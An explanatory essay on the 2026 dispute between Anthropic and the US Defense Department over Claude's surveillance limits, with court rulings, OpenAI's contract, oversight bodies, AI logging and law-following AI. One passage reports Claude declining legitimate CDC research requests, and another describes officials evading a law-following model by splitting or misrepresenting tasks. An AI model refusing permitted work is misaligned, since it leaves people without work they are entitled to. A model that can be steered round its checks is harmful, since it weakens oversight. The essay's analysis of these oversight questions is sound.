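Even if no law stops an agency from using AI to list likely protesters, the company that makes the AI might refuse, or an inspector might find out and object. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal work.

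### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed chronology of the dispute.

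On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary, kept exchanging draft clauses on respectful terms. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

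Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning, writing "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

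The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department's objection was to a supplier deciding which lawful operations could use its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the department in court. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that commanders cannot plan operations when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something they depend on.

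Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible with surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also doubted that Claude was reliable enough and thought it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Much of this disagreement is over the word "illegal". Tapping Americans' calls without a court order is generally illegal, but an agency may well be able to legally buy a year of a city's location records and analyze them with an AI model. Parnell might not call that mass surveillance, while Anthropic probably would. The department could therefore be sincere and still be restricted by the clause. But it had reason to dislike a vague clause, because people have argued for years about whether Section 702 is mass surveillance, and an analyst would not want to depend on a company's opinion of it.

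### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a national-security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

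Lin's order relies heavily on the government's behaviour. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, officials warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. Hegseth had also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. Lin stressed that the department was free to buy its AI from somebody else.

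The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, from 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, in reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

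In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that manipulating something can simply mean controlling it skilfully, without any bad motive. He noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas found no retaliation because, in his view, the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential and not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. He wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine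 how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She wrote that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk merely by being willing to enforce a restriction that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic, warns that the ruling will make ordinary licence terms dangerous for suppliers.

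The wording of the 2018 law partly supports each side. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others may not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of things that saboteurs and spies do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe quite different threats. The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, so the law's wording does not fully explain their disagreement.

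Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. The two rulings leave Anthropic in roughly the position MeriTalk described after the courts' preliminary decisions in the spring. The Pentagon excludes the company from its contracts and bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still use it.

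### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The contract cited existing surveillance law. OpenAI said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved.

Critics replied that existing law was the problem, since it lets agencies buy Americans' data. Within days, OpenAI and the department added that the AI must not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

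The amended terms seem to prohibit some things that the law allows, which makes them closer to Anthropic's than the first version was. But a department lawyer could argue that a search for foreign agents that also collects data on thousands of Americans is not intentional surveillance of them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public as lies. He had just lost the business to a competitor, so he was not a neutral judge, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

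OpenAI's approach may have one advantage, which is that a company that runs the model itself could in principle notice and block a forbidden use, while a contract clause alone cannot. How much the company would notice depends on how much data the customer lets it keep. Government contracts often require the supplier to retain none, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (July 2026).

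### How much a company can prevent

Anthropic could not have enforced its own terms. The government version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but according to Lin's order, the company sees neither the scores nor the requests, and the scoring cannot block anything. If an analyst used Claude to profile protesters on a classified network, Anthropic would learn of it only if somebody told the company.

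Limits that a company trains into the model itself work even on requests the company never sees, because the model can decline them. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. This inconvenienced scientists doing legitimate work, and Anthropic helped to fix it. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals by Claude among the reasons for treating it as a security risk. If the ruling stands, a supplier that wants military contracts has good reason to avoid training limits into its models, even though no other kind of limit works on requests it cannot see.

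A refusal also achieves little if a competitor agrees. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If five companies make a good enough model and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is about two in three, and the government needs only one. It may not need a leading model to read messages. An agency can download an openly available model and run it on its own computers, subject only to the model's licence.

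Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. A smaller company might have given in by the deadline. Yet the government still wanted the technology. Lin cites news reports that by April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Such demand gives a company some bargaining power for as long as its product stays ahead of its competitors'.

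Employees could make it harder for the government to switch suppliers. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Forethought proposes organising AI researchers across companies around shared limits, enforced by boycotts, because their employers can't easily replace them. Researchers may soon become easier to replace, since AI already does a growing share of their work.

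Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation is strange, given that Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, but one episode supports it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but in an emergency, a private company whose executives voters cannot remove would have been deciding whether a military operation went ahead.

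Company executives could also reverse a ban on mass surveillance from one year to the next, in return for a contract or lenient regulation. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check and says the industry needs stronger ones. Company limits are probably most useful as a temporary delay and as a way for the public to learn what a government has asked for. The Anthropic dispute has prompted Congress to discuss AI surveillance, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

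### Overseers and their present state

Official overseers have a better claim than a company to decide what the government may do, but several in the United States have lost people or powers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reports helped to discredit the phone-records programme, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one. A trial judge ruled that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit blocked the order to reinstate those two members. Without a quorum the board cannot vote to open a new investigation.

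In the same month, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, including the one at the Defense Department. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice, and he gave none. A federal judge found the firings unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security cut nearly all the staff of the office that handled civil-rights complaints against agencies such as ICE.

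As these dismissals show, oversight within the executive branch is vulnerable because the president can remove the overseers and argue about the legality afterwards. Congressional oversight is harder to remove: the president appoints the head of Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but only Congress can remove that person. Forethought wants the GAO to be able to audit AI in national-security agencies, and wants Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it scientific advice until 1995. Forethought also recommends training lawmakers and judges to use AI, because it believes people who don't understand a system cannot supervise it.

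Congress has to pass bills on defence and intelligence every year, and Forethought suggests adding rules on AI to them. The timing may be good, because Democrats will control both chambers from January and have an incentive to investigate a Republican president. That incentive disappears when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies can also withhold classified records or interfere with investigations. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators who were examining the agency's use of torture.

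### Logs and whistleblowers

Forethought's most specific proposal is that agencies should log everything they do with AI. The logs would legally be federal records, so destroying them would be an offence, and software would report suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. AI is in one respect easier to supervise than people, because an AI system leaves a record of each request and often of the reasoning behind its answer, whereas officials can agree on something in person without leaving a record.

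A similar check has already worked. EFF found hundreds of protest-related searches on Flock's number-plate network because the network logs searches and the reasons officers give for them. But an officer who expects outsiders to read the log can type "investigation" as the reason. Volume is also a problem. If an agency makes 10 million requests a day and software flags one in a thousand, inspectors have 10,000 flags to check, which would take 200 inspectors checking 50 a day each. They could use AI to narrow the list, but if they use the same model as the agency, it may overlook the same things.

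A ruler could also use the logs against officials, because a complete record of who asked what, and who declined to proceed, would show which analysts had doubts about an order. Someone outside the agency therefore needs to hold the logs, and even Congress might struggle to keep them safe.

Overseers can rarely learn an order's real purpose from logs, so they still need people who will tell them. Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national-security agencies talk to Congress more freely. Currently, intelligence employees are generally expected to take urgent complaints through an inspector general first. That route depends on the inspector, and Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, lost his job a few months later.

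As automation leaves fewer people who know what an agency is doing, it becomes easier to find out which of them talked. An investigator can identify a leaker more easily when six people have read a secret file than when 2,000 have, especially if phone records show that one of the six has been near a newspaper's office. The other five might then be afraid to talk, even if a law protects whistleblowers.

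### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If fewer people are there to refuse illegal orders, the AI might refuse them instead. This is the idea behind "law-following AI", which Forethought summarises as training government AI systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, who developed the proposal, call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and will break the law for them. Amodei similarly suggests that autonomous weapons could be trained to seek out and respond to legitimate authorities such as courts.

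If an official asks such a system to find every judge who has criticised the president and search their tax returns for mistakes, the system should decline, because federal law restricts access to tax returns. A human clerk might also refuse, but the clerk depends on the salary and can be replaced by someone more compliant, whereas every copy of the model would give the same answer.

Forethought lists several questions that remain open, including which laws the AI should follow and how sure it must be that an action is illegal. Other problems are practical:

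- The official could split the job up. A system that only sees a request to check some tax returns for errors has no way of knowing that the taxpayers are judges the president dislikes.
- The official could lie. If a system is told that a court has approved a search, it needs some way to check with the court.
- Much of the surveillance that worries people is legal, so even a perfectly law-abiding model could still list a city's likely protest organisers.

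Law-following AI would therefore make good surveillance laws more effective but would not make up for missing ones. A narrower version would only forbid AI systems from helping to undermine the constitutional order. It would not restrict most surveillance, but it might matter a great deal in a coup if the model could recognise one. Anyone asked only to locate 15 phones on the night of martial law in Seoul would have found that hard.

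The other difficulty is that the government chooses what it buys. It can test a model before installing it and reject one that refuses too often, or it can retrain an open model to obey. For AI systems to keep following the law, Congress would have to require it by statute, and someone outside the agency would have to test the systems it actually uses.

### AI and privacy tools for citizens

Amodei also proposes a right for citizens. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. He suggests that courts or Congress could derive this from existing rights to due process and to a lawyer. (Anthropic would presumably sell some of that AI.)

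Access to AI models as good as the government's could help defendants a good deal against selective enforcement. They could use software to check whether the president's friends had committed the same offence, or to find errors in the case. People who cannot afford lawyers would benefit most. But the government would still have better information, because it holds everyone's records while defendants have only their own. Access to a model also doesn't help someone who never learns that the government has acted, like the organiser whose visa renewal fails to arrive. The government may also get the best models first. Forethought mentions a 2026 executive order giving parts of the government privileged access to leading models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

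Privacy technology works at an earlier stage, by preventing the government from obtaining information. End-to-end encryption does this for messages, and storing data on people's own devices can do it for other records. Google can no longer answer geofence warrants because Location History is now on users' phones, and a new president cannot change that by appointing an official who is more willing to allow surveillance.

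These tools protect only some of what people reveal. Encryption usually hides what a message says but may not hide who sent it, to whom or when. People also can't encrypt their faces in the street or the tax returns they file. Forethought concedes that the same tools can hide people who are plotting to seize power. The tools also protect ordinary criminals, which is why police in many democracies want access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored files from new British users, reportedly because the government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

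### Which safeguards could withstand a hostile government

The oversight board and the inspectors general probably could not for long stop a president who wanted to use AI to watch opponents and did not care whether it was legal, since Trump was able to dismiss them in a week. Logging would last only until someone at the agency switched it off. Contract terms would fail even sooner if nobody outside could see a breach. A president who controlled the models could also have them retrained to obey.

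Safeguards that the president doesn't control have a better chance of working. Federal judges have life tenure, Congress controls the money, and state governments run their own police and courts. A president can ignore any of them, but usually has to do so openly. Whistleblowers, who will need courage and probably encryption, are also most useful when they go to someone the president doesn't control, because a leak to a newspaper works even if every official channel is closed.

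Deleting surveillance records quickly limits what a later government can misuse. If a state deletes its number-plate scans after three minutes, the next government can start keeping new ones but cannot get the old ones back. Encrypted messaging and AI models that people run on their own computers also keep working after a change of government. A government could ban them and search people's phones at checkpoints, as the police did in Xinjiang, but this requires a large police force and is obvious to the public.

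Several safeguards are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of five overseers has a 30 per cent chance of discovering an illegal programme within a year. If they work independently, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will discover it. If all five depend on the same president for their jobs, a single round of dismissals could reduce that chance to almost zero. A sixth overseer inside the executive branch would therefore add less protection than one that answers to Congress or a court.

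None of these safeguards would stop a government whose police, judges and soldiers already obeyed it. They help most before then, while a president still needs the cooperation of people who could refuse. Firing inspectors or banning encryption takes time and attracts attention, which gives voters, legislators and officers some warning while they can still act.
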